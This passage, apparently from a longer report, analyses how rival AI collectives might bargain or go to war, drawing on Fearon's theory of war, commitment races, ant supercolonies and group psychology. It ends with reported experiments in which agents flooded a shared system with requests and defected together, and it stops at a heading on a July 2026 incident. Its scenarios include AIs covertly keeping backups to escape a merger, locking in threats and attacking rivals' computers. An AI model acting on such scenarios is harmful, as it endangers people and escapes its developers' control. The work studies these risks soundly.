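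According to Fearon, two fully rational opponents with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning. If they disagree, one must know something the other does not, or at least one is reasoning imperfectly about a complicated situation. They could share what they know, but each may have a reason to keep it secret. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win such a war. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed a boast about Japanese strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat it.

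Bluffing can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 units, and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would cost A 10 units, but only B knows whether it would cost B 10 or 30. B will concede up to 70 units if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 30. A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B's cost is 30. If A demands 70, B will accept either way. If A demands 90, it has a 75 per cent chance of getting 90 and a 25 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 80, so A does better by risking war. B could say that its cost is 10, but it would say the same if its cost were 30. Fearon proved, for a model of this kind, that letting B make such announcements changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

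A side may even fight to change how others see it. Fearon suggested that a small state might fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to conquer, and that a rising state might fight to show that it is stronger than others think. A collective with several rivals would have the same reasons to fight, because a concession to one could encourage demands from the rest.

AIs could probably reduce this problem a great deal. If B can prove how strong it is, A does not need to take its word. Economists have found that when such proof is possible, weaker players often reveal their strength too. The strongest type reveals its strength, which makes anyone who stays silent look weaker, so the next strongest type has a reason to reveal its own, and so on. But this process can fail when the evidence is dangerous to share.

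*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country fights rather than prove its strength, because the proof would also reveal a weak point. Country 1 offers country 2 part of a disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but would lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack unless it knows which is right. Inspectors who measured the army would also discover the weak point. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 fights instead of letting the inspectors in.

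DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device before revealing anything. B's device reveals B's secrets only if A's device has committed to the agreed plan, which rules out using those secrets for an attack. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can make any feasible outcome stable, including any efficient one, as long as each side expects at least as much from it as it could get while the others punished it. An outcome is efficient if no side could do better without another doing worse.

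The proof assumes that disclosures are always true and that devices bind their owners completely. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack these abilities. Shulman's sealed inspection teams might need less trust for this problem, because they could report an army's strength without revealing where to attack it. In either case, A and B would still have to choose one of the many outcomes they could make stable.

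Secrecy also doesn't seem to explain some human wars. Powell (2006) reports in *War as a Commitment Problem* that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Powell also points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If more knowledge can lead to war, two AIs that could read each other perfectly might still fight.

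### When one side is growing stronger

A deal may fail because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. Suppose A and B will divide 100 units in each of 11 periods. If they fight a war, each side loses 10 units once, and the winner takes all 100 units in every remaining period. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but that probability will rise to 0.9 after the first period. Both sides know all of this.

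| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 650 | 430 |
| Peace, if A gives up the whole first period | At least 890 | At most 210 |

If B attacks now, its expected total is 0.4 × 1,100 − 10 = 430. If B waits, A can expect 0.9 × 1,000 − 10 = 890 from fighting in the second period, so A will not accept less than 890 of the remaining 1,000 units. That leaves B at most 110, or 210 if B also gets everything in the first period, so B does better by attacking immediately.

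Both would prefer a deal that gave A 660 and B 440 over the 11 periods. A might sincerely offer it, but after the first period A could demand more, and B would be too weak to refuse. Fearon stressed that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and that it need not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about how Russia would use its growing power in the Balkans, which made them more willing to risk a general war.

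The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance rises by 0.03 in each period, so that it reaches 0.9 only in the last one. After the first period, the value of war to B falls from 430 to 360. A can compensate B for this loss by giving it 70 of the first period's 100 units, and can do the same with smaller amounts in later periods. Powell found that the main kinds of commitment problem all involve large, rapid shifts of power.

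This is a problem for rival AIs because their relative strength might change much faster than that of human states. A collective that discovered a better way to design chips or train its members might overtake its rival before they finished negotiating.

A could avoid the war by limiting its growth. If its later chance of winning were only 0.65, B could get 340 by fighting in the second period, so A would have to offer at least that much. Adding the 100 units from the first period would give B 440, which is better than attacking now. A would keep 660, more than the 650 it expects from an immediate war. Fearon compares this with European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make similar gains. Similarly, a collective might give its rival some of its own computers.

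AIs could also write their promises into programs that read each other, but B would need proof that A's program would stay in control while A grew. A collective that rebuilds itself every few weeks would find that proof especially hard to provide.

Vinge's arms race between two states is an extreme version of the same problem. If the first state to build a superhuman mind wins permanently, the leader's chance of victory will soon rise to almost 1, so the state that is behind has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. Better spying could calm both states if it showed that neither was close, but the weaker state could also learn exactly how little time it had left.

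War could also break out between those who have a working singleton and those who are trying to develop one, as Zweibelson (2023) describes in *The Singleton Paradox*. Zweibelson uses "singleton" for an AI that makes the central decisions for an organisation or a society. By Bostrom's stricter definition, the AI would not yet be a singleton while such a war was possible. Under Fearon's model, the side with the AI would want to act before its lead disappeared, and the others would want to act before that lead became permanent.

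The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. A and B would face the same problem over electricity, since A could use every unit that B concedes to run more members. Fearon suggests in unpublished work that this leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a sudden jump in strength. War should therefore be less likely over electricity, which can be divided very finely, than over a chip factory, which cannot.

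Powell describes another case in which peace can be worse than war. Suppose A's strength stays constant, but each side must spend 10 units per period on defence to deter an attack. Over 11 periods they spend 220 units and have 880 left to share. If they fight at the start and the winner no longer needs defences, they expect 650 and 430, or 1,080 in total. No division of 880 units can give each side what it expects from war. To avoid war, they would need to disarm together, and each would need proof that the other had done so.

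### The advantage of striking first

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeating the encounter does not help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

Suppose two collectives, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100 units, and war would cost each of them 10. A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does. A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, so it needs more than 65 to stay peaceful. B can expect 55 − 10 = 45 from its own surprise attack, so it needs more than 45, which leaves less than 55 for A. No split of the prize can keep both from attacking. If A's probabilities of winning were instead 0.65 and 0.55, any share for A between 55 and 65 would keep the peace. In general, no stable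 deal exists if the advantage of attacking first is larger than the combined costs of war.

Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought such an advantage usually makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of safe deals.

The abilities of AIs could make war more or less likely. A collective that secretly finds a flaw in a rival's computer security may be able to use it only until the rival repairs it, which rewards an early attack. It also cannot reveal the flaw in negotiations, because the rival would then repair it. But a collective with hidden backups and enough spare computers to run them could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so its rival would gain less from attacking first. Both sides would be safer if each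 could check that the other had such backups without learning where they were.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some things seem impossible to share. Suppose only one collective can control a power grid, and control is worth 100 units. With the earlier odds and costs, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. A lottery that gives A the grid with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both would prefer it. Sicilian Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate building contracts. A could also keep the grid and pay B. For these reasons, Fearon found indivisible prizes a weaker explanation of war than secrecy or broken promises.

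Powell went further and argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, because it is hard to make the loser of a lottery accept the result. If B loses, it has nothing, while a war is still worth 30 to it. B would then attack, and A knows this before the draw.

AIs that can bind themselves would have an advantage in avoiding such a war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would normally go to war over some territory. They instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had in the war. This also suits AIs with all-or-nothing goals, such as Dai's rival makers of paperclips and staples. But A and B would first have to agree on each side's odds of winning the war, so the lottery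 works best once they have solved the problem of secrecy.

### Racing to make a demand first

The ability to make binding promises can cause a war. In the first example, A wants a share close to 70, and B wants A's share to be close to 50. If A first binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 69, B can only accept or go to war, and accepting is better for B. B can do the same to A by binding itself first. If both bind themselves before seeing what the other has done, they will fight even though both know the odds and could have agreed on 60.

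In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race. He compares it to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash. According to Kokotajlo, agents that care only about consequences will threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to threats that others have made credible. They therefore have a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully or learning much about each other.

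His example involves two AGIs that rewrite themselves to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying, because each uses a different rule for a fair bargain. For instance, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and neither side gets any without a deal. A can use only 50 units, while B can use all 100. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which gives A about 33 and B about 67. If A has bound itself to punish B for offering it less than 50, and B has bound itself to punish A for taking more than 33, they will go to war even though both definitions of fairness are reasonable.

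Humans rarely ruin themselves this way, partly because they worry about their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves to commitments. Kokotajlo thought AGIs could make a devastating commitment simply by changing their code. Reputation might also matter less to an AI that did not expect to meet many other powerful agents. He was not certain the problem would be serious.

Two AIs might end up in a disastrous conflict because neither will promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. An AI known to back down would invite high demands, so each might prefer a promise with no exceptions.

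*Boomerang*, a protocol from another researcher, would add a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. Participants would announce their commitments, then confirm or cancel them, taking the others' decisions into account. This could prevent some accidental clashes, but rivals would have to adopt the protocol before the race began, and each would have to believe that the other had not already committed in secret.

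In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligence could resist pressure from another by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster. That would still help A and B if they had committed to shares of 61 and 40, which together exceed the supply by only 1 unit.

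### Keeping the threats but reducing the damage

Two collectives that cannot agree on a fair split might still agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, studied people who let representatives bargain for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the representatives' instructions that leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have bargained, so the sides do not need to predict who would have won.

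In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) work through a version of Chicken. A's payoff is listed first, then B's.

| Moves | Original game | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

B can also concede everything, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose this by itself, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces the largest total, which the players can share if they can make binding payments.

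Under the agreement, each side writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time. If A wrote "dare" and B wrote "swerve", B concedes and A pays it 3 units, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both wrote "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

Every payoff in the new game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice, and any reasoning that would have led one to dare in the original should lead it to dare here. Each result is at least as good for both players as it was in the original, so they can accept the agreement even if each privately expects the other to swerve. It would have been harder to agree to toss a coin over who swerves, because a player who expected to win would have refused.

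Such improvements do not exist in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made the improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell bets on the result to an outsider, the improvements can exist in almost any game that is not purely a fight over a fixed total. But two collectives that had absorbed everyone else would have no outsider to bet with.

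DiGiovanni and colleagues designed programs that renegotiate after a failure. Each program starts with its normal demand and checks whether the two demands would lead to a bad outcome. If so, it proposes something better for both, and the programs switch to the new outcome if their proposals match. In a more flexible version, each program lists several acceptable outcomes, and the programs choose one that is on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player would want a program that guarantees that player at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome.

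This guarantee is most useful when a war would be worse than surrender. If A and B are dividing 100 units, a split that gives one side everything is also efficient, so the other side may be guaranteed nothing. The proof also assumes that each side can read the other's program exactly and believes that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

Reducing the damage could also encourage higher demands, just as insurance can encourage carelessness. If both sides know that daring now risks a loss of 2 instead of 9, they might change their demands. In the Chicken example, the other payoffs change too, which keeps the balance between daring and swerving the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the wider problem as open, since each side may agree only if it is sure that the agreement did not influence the other's original demands.

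It also describes a risk that developers could block these agreements by accident. An AI could reduce the harm from threats that are carried out by adopting a surrogate goal, which is something it starts to care about so that its enemies will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. A developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible rule against misalignment. But if a war had killed the humans who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

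The damage might also be small without any agreement. One participant in an online discussion suggested that an AI war could consist mainly of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, until one side saw that it could not win and surrendered. The loser might keep some influence, and the war might destroy no property. This was a guess based partly on a trend from hunter-gatherers who killed all the men of a defeated group to modern states with laws of war, but the two world wars show that the trend is unreliable.

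Accurate prediction would make early surrender more likely, because the losing side would recognise its position sooner. But the loser also has to trust the winner. Surrendering usually means giving up weapons, which strengthens the winner and leaves the loser unable to enforce the terms. A collective that expected its rival to delete it after it surrendered would do better to keep fighting, even with a very small chance of winning.

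## Whether unity within a group breeds hostility to outsiders

Fearon's causes of war can apply to any two sides with conflicting goals, however united each side is. Unity might make war more likely if the bonds within a group also make its members hostile to outsiders. The closest natural tests are ant colonies that cover whole regions, human groups, and organisms that formed when rivals joined.

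### Ants at peace across a thousand kilometres

Argentine ants form supercolonies, colonies that can keep growing as long as they find suitable land. As Moffett (2012) describes in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, the largest runs about 1,000 kilometres through California and has branches in Europe, Australia, New Zealand, Hawaii and Japan. A worker carried from one branch to another joins the local workforce after a brief inspection at most.

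This supercolony meets others near San Diego. Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006), in *When supercolonies collide*, found abrupt borders at 16 places where supercolonies touch. They visited nine of these every week for six months and saw intense fighting throughout. Seethaler (2006), in *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*, reports Thomas's estimate that the battles around one of the smaller supercolonies killed at least 15 million workers in that time.

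The genetic difference between two nests predicted whether their ants would fight, but the distance between them did not. On a scale where 0 means no genetic difference, the average was 0.08 for nests in the same supercolony and 0.29 for nests in different supercolonies.

Ants recognise each other by a blend of waxy chemicals on their bodies. A young worker is thought to learn its colony's blend and then compare it with that of every ant it meets, usually attacking ants that do not match. In *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, Van Wilgenburg, Mariotta and Tsutsui (2022) tested whether diet could change this recognition. They gave ants at 32 nest sites four kinds of extra food for four weeks. Whatever they ate, the ants stayed peaceful towards their own supercolony and hostile to another one. But in earlier laboratory work, ants that ate one species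 of cockroach were attacked by their own colony mates within minutes, apparently because the food had changed their scent.

This kind of recognition allows very large societies. Moffett contrasts ants, which only have to check a badge, with chimpanzees and elephants, which must remember every member of their group and rarely live in groups of more than 100. AI collectives could use cryptographic keys in the same way, which would let billions of agents trust each other without having met. But they would also share the ants' weaknesses. A faulty software update that changed some members' keys could make a collective attack its own members, and an agent with a stolen key could enter unnoticed.

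A badge also doesn't show whether its holder is helping. The workers in a large supercolony may be almost unrelated to the ants they feed, so by Hamilton's rule their help should not last. *Genetic clusters and sex-biased gene flow in a unicolonial Formica ant* explains that selection should then favour selfish females that become queens instead of working. *Societies Drifting Apart*, a study of another ant species, reports the suggestion that supercolonies are therefore an evolutionary dead end. No ant species known to form supercolonies has a closest relative that also forms them. A collective of AIs that checked only keys would be similarly vulnerable to members that kept the key but stopped working for the group.

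Ants in a supercolony are also only loosely united. The biologist Deborah Gordon denies that a supercolony functions as one colony, because in her field studies ants shared food mainly within local clusters of nests. Moffett replies that the clusters are one society because they do not fight and their ants accept each other. Both could be right about the facts. Ants at opposite ends of California tolerate each other but do not coordinate, so a supercolony is a weaker union than a collective of AIs with shared plans.

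The ants also did not make peace with former enemies. In Argentina, colonies are usually tens or hundreds of metres wide, and each year other colonies replace about a third of those at a given place. Moffett argues that the same ants grew into giant colonies abroad because they met few equal competitors. The borders near San Diego probably exist because people brought in ants from several colonies separately. A single colony might also split into enemies. Moffett notes that an isolated population on Corsica may be evolving a different scent from the rest of its supercolony. Two halves of an AI collective that lost contact and updated themselves separately could likewise start to fail each other's checks.

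Fighting can burden a large group less than a small one. *Supercolonies* (2010), a post on the blog Adventures Among Ants, points out that a big society has a huge population relative to the length of its borders, so it can fight constantly with little harm to the society as a whole. If ants are evenly spread over a circular territory and only those within 10 metres of the border fight, 19 per cent of them fight when the radius is 100 metres, but only 0.2 per cent when it is 10 kilometres. An AI collective has no such border, since an attacker could reach any server connected to the internet, but a large collective could still assign a tiny fraction of its members to a permanent conflict.

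### A model in which altruism and war evolve together

Ants respond to strangers by instinct, so their behaviour does not show whether caring about a group makes its members hostile to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modelled how altruism and hostility to other groups might have evolved together in early humans. Some people in the model are altruists, who help their group even when doing so harms them. Each person is also either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because everyone else is friendly to outsiders or unwilling to die for the group.

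Altruism and parochialism are both disadvantages within a group. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but shares it equally with 25 others and gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person misses the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups. Tolerant people who are not altruists therefore have the most children, unless war changes the result.

A companion document, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), gives the steps. In each generation, each of 20 groups of 26 people meets another group. The chance that a meeting is friendly is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other. If 50 per cent of group 1 and 80 per cent of group 2 are tolerant, the meeting is friendly with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and hostile with probability 0.6.

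A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. If group 1 has 40 per cent and group 2 has 10 per cent, war has probability 0.3. Group 1 then wins with probability 0.65, and otherwise the war is a draw. On average, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If group 1 wins, each remaining member of group 2 also dies with probability 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, and children of group 1 take the places of the dead.

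Choi and Bowles ran their model for 50,000 generations, starting with no altruists and no parochials. The population spent most of its time near one of two states.

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | About 15% | About 85% |
| Parochials | About 15% | About 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | Two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | Three-quarters |

Altruism and parochialism could have spread only together. They spread because groups with many parochial altruists replaced groups with few, even though each parochial altruist would have had more children by being tolerant or selfish. A switch from peace to war could take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed only 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeology and studies of hunter-gatherers.

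Wars were most common when 40 to 70 per cent of people were parochial altruists. Above that level, groups were more evenly matched and fought less, although most of their meetings were still hostile. Two equally united AI collectives might similarly remain enemies without fighting often. Larger groups and more migration also reduced war, because they made the groups more alike.

The model shows that selection between groups can preserve loyalty and hostility together. It does not show that loyalty causes hostility, since the two traits have separate genes and Choi and Bowles assumed that only people with both would fight. They stressed that they had no evidence that such genes exist. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. A cultural version, in which people's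 preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, remains possible.

Böhm and colleagues tested the cultural version in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by how people divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how people divided money between a group member and an outsider, with nothing for themselves. In four of the studies, more altruistic people were less parochial, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. In the fifth, among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples, the two traits were unrelated.

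In games between rival groups, devotion to a group did the most harm when the group could gain only at the other side's expense. Fans of two rival German football clubs could keep their money or spend it in a way that helped their own side and hurt the other. Both altruism and parochialism made them more likely to spend it. American Democrats and Republicans played a similar game with an extra option that helped their own side and hurt nobody. Altruists gave mainly to that option, especially if they were not parochial.

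Hostility can also produce unity. Nyangatom who lived near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own people than those who lived several days' walk away, but no more parochial. The difference in generosity may have other causes, and almost everyone in both areas was already parochial towards the enemy group. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review by Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022), describes how chimpanzees cooperate and stay together when rival groups threaten them. If threats make groups more united, finding that united groups fight more would not prove that unity caused the fighting.

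### Why groups compete more than individuals

Experiments can separate these effects by having people play the same game alone or as members of a group. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons from games such as the prisoner's dilemma and found that groups generally competed more than individuals, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect.

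The size of the effect varies with the set-up. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) had 398 students play once, without discussion. Those who thought they were playing for a group of about ten chose to compete 74 per cent of the time, and those who played as individuals did so 63 per cent of the time. The gap was wider in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both sides have equal power, at 69 per cent for those playing for a group and 43 per cent for individuals.

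Wildschut and Insko list five explanations. Groups may trust each other less than individuals do. Members may encourage each other to be greedy, or feel less responsible because nobody can tell who made the choice. They may think that loyalty requires them to favour their own side, or they may excuse their own greed as concern for their teammates. In the 2025 experiment, the wish to earn more than the other side best matched the pattern of competition, although this was only a correlation.

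An earlier experiment supports the explanation based on loyalty. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) put 236 female students in separate cubicles. Each talked to an opponent by video for a minute, then chose whether to cooperate or compete. When participants expected to discuss their choices afterwards with the people on their side of the room, group members competed 50 per cent of the time and individuals 14 per cent. When choices were private, the figures were 26 and 17 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

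This result matters for machines that can read each other's thoughts, because none of their choices would be private. This openness would help a collective catch selfish members, but it could also expose any member who treated a rival fairly. Whether it made the collective more aggressive would depend on what its members expected of each other. Copies trained to keep promises to outsiders could use the same openness to enforce those promises.

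Some of the other explanations apply less well. Copies that keep full records cannot stay anonymous within the group, and a collective that could read its rival's code would have less reason to distrust it. The 2003 review also found a smaller effect when the opponent reciprocated than when it always cooperated. Rival collectives might therefore do better by reciprocating firmly than by cooperating unconditionally.

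*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* notes that people favour their own side even when researchers divide them into groups with no resources to fight over. AI models learn from human writing and may have picked up this bias, which researchers can test directly. But favouring a teammate in a laboratory is far from starting a war. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, found that being in a group increased competition more than facing a group did. Collectives of AIs might therefore be somewhat competitive even towards a lone AI that belongs to none of them.

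### Former rivals that became one organism

Evolution has also joined organisms that were once separate. More than a billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside another single-celled organism. Its descendants are mitochondria, which release energy from food in the cells of animals and plants. Most of the genes that mitochondria need have moved to the cell's nucleus, so mitochondria can no longer live alone.

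The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called it a major evolutionary transition when units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells into bodies, and some insects into colonies.

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that symbiogenesis, the joining of separate organisms into a new one, is a main source of complexity in life. A union can combine two sets of working abilities at once, whereas mutation usually changes an organism in small steps. In computer experiments he ran with colleagues, a program repeatedly joined two short strings of random code, ran the result and split it again. Strings that copied themselves eventually appeared, and he thinks they grew more complex largely because simpler ones combined. If he is right, rivals that can join may often gain more than rivals that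 fight, which is also the hope behind Dai's mergers.

Joining does not remove the temptation to cheat. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours can spread through the body, which is how cancer starts. Several arrangements keep this under control:

- **A shared future.** A mitochondrion usually leaves descendants only if the cell around it does, so harming the cell harms its own line.
- **A fresh start from one cell.** Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells start out genetically almost identical, and most cheating cells die with the body they arose in.
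- **Inheritance from one parent.** Most animals get their mitochondria only from their mother, which prevents two lines from competing inside the same cell.
- **Policing.** Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay, and Argentine ants kill queens whose scent has changed.

AI collectives could copy most of these. Restarting members from one saved state, as Shulman proposed, works like the single egg, and inspecting members' code is a form of policing. A shared future is harder to arrange, because either side of a merger could secretly keep a backup and leave.

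These unions brought peace between the partners, but not with everyone else. Cells with mitochondria still eat bacteria, and animals still eat each other. Policing may make it easier to reject outsiders, because it needs a way to tell members from non-members. Moffett compares an ant colony's scent to the markers on cells that help the immune system find invaders. But ants also kill strangers at the border, while an immune system attacks what enters the body and leaves other bodies alone. An AI collective could likewise delete every unknown program on its own servers without touching anyone else's.

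Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw a more hopeful lesson for AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, and they expect the next to be a mixed society of humans and AIs instead of a single giant mind. Agents could split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results. Institutions would hold this society together through defined roles, just as a court relies on the roles of judge, attorney and jury regardless of who fills them. Some AIs would have the job of checking others.

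Roles of this kind could let AIs from different makers cooperate without a common origin, which ants cannot do. But the argument is an analogy with human history, and human institutions have often failed to keep the peace between armed states. A court of AIs would need a way to deal with a collective strong enough to ignore its rulings.

### Whether AI collectives would meet the same conditions

None of these cases shows that unity is enough to cause hostility. Unity and hostility occur together most reliably when groups compete for something in fixed supply, identify members by a shared marker, and survive or disappear as groups.

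Competition over a fixed resource is likely in the short run. In Choi and Bowles's model, the number of places never grows, so one group's descendants can take over more of them only when others die. Two collectives that need the same electricity this month are in a similar position. If they can build another power station for less than a war would cost, each can help itself without hurting the other, much as American party members could help their own side without hurting the other party. That option disappears if a collective wants all the energy it can ever reach, because then anything a rival uses is a loss to it.

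AI collectives will almost certainly use badges, since checking a key takes much less computation than analysing a mind. Unlike an ant's scent, a key can be issued to an outsider, and it can grant limited access. Two collectives could give each other's inspectors temporary keys or create a common key for joint projects. But fear of stolen keys would push them towards narrower badges and harsher treatment of strangers.

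Selection between groups is the least certain condition, and its effect depends on what makes a group succeed. If collectives grow by attracting customers, attacking outsiders usually hurts their business, and the gains from trade favour tolerance. If they grow by seizing each other's data centres, selection favours the combination of loyalty and hostility that spread in the model.

Selection may also be too slow to matter, since the model's population needed many generations to change and there may be only a handful of AI collectives. But a military that trained its agents to sacrifice themselves for their own side and to treat the other side's agents as enemies would create parochial altruists in a single generation.

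## How today's AI agents behave inside a group

Nobody has yet built a collective as united as the ones described so far. But developers now run hundreds or thousands of AI agents at once, and researchers have begun to record what these agents do when they can read each other's work and messages. An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a program for running code.

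Agents in a group may act alike for different reasons. If they share a goal, some may accept losses so that the group can succeed. If they imitate each other, they will copy what others do, even when it helps nobody. If a developer trained them in the same way, they may make the same choices without interacting. The reason matters for relations between collectives because agents that share a goal might defend it against outsiders, while imitators could pick up either aggression or restraint from the agents whose output they read.

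### Working on one project

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each group had a forum and a shared store of code. Each group ran for 12 hours on one of five Claude models.

The games ran at speeds that did not suit humans, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Assigning roles made little difference. The games were bad whether the groups were told only to form teams, were given a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, or had a chief executive whose orders the others had to follow.

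The newer models coordinated better. An agent that wants to change the shared code submits a proposal, which must be merged with everyone else's work. With the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposals merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Their groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 proposals but merged few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its proposals while its agents also edited each other's files.

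Groups did better at a job they could divide. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, discuss their work on a forum and review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison was uneven in the group's favour, because the group used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to search each project's core. Within those core areas, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. Still, only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This is some evidence against the worry that copies of one model can gain only from working in parallel.

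Agents that could communicate freely did not always pool what they knew. In another test, groups of four had to make a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had a fact that the others lacked, which helped to identify the right one. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups based on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human committees make the same mistake. Sandberg's fear of groupthink in a borganism seems to apply even when there is no dissent to suppress.

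### Making the same choice without contact

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like agreement but probably comes from their shared training. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents based on one model started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents chose the same title for their first story, although nobody had suggested a subject.

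Acting alike can be harmful when many agents try to get the same thing. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, they sent it up to 30 automatic requests per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. The argument for cooperation between copies assumes that they will choose alike. These agents did, but they chose the option that left them all worse off.

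Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Agents in one company's collective would still have much in common, so one agent's mistake could quickly spread to the rest.

### The July 2026 incident

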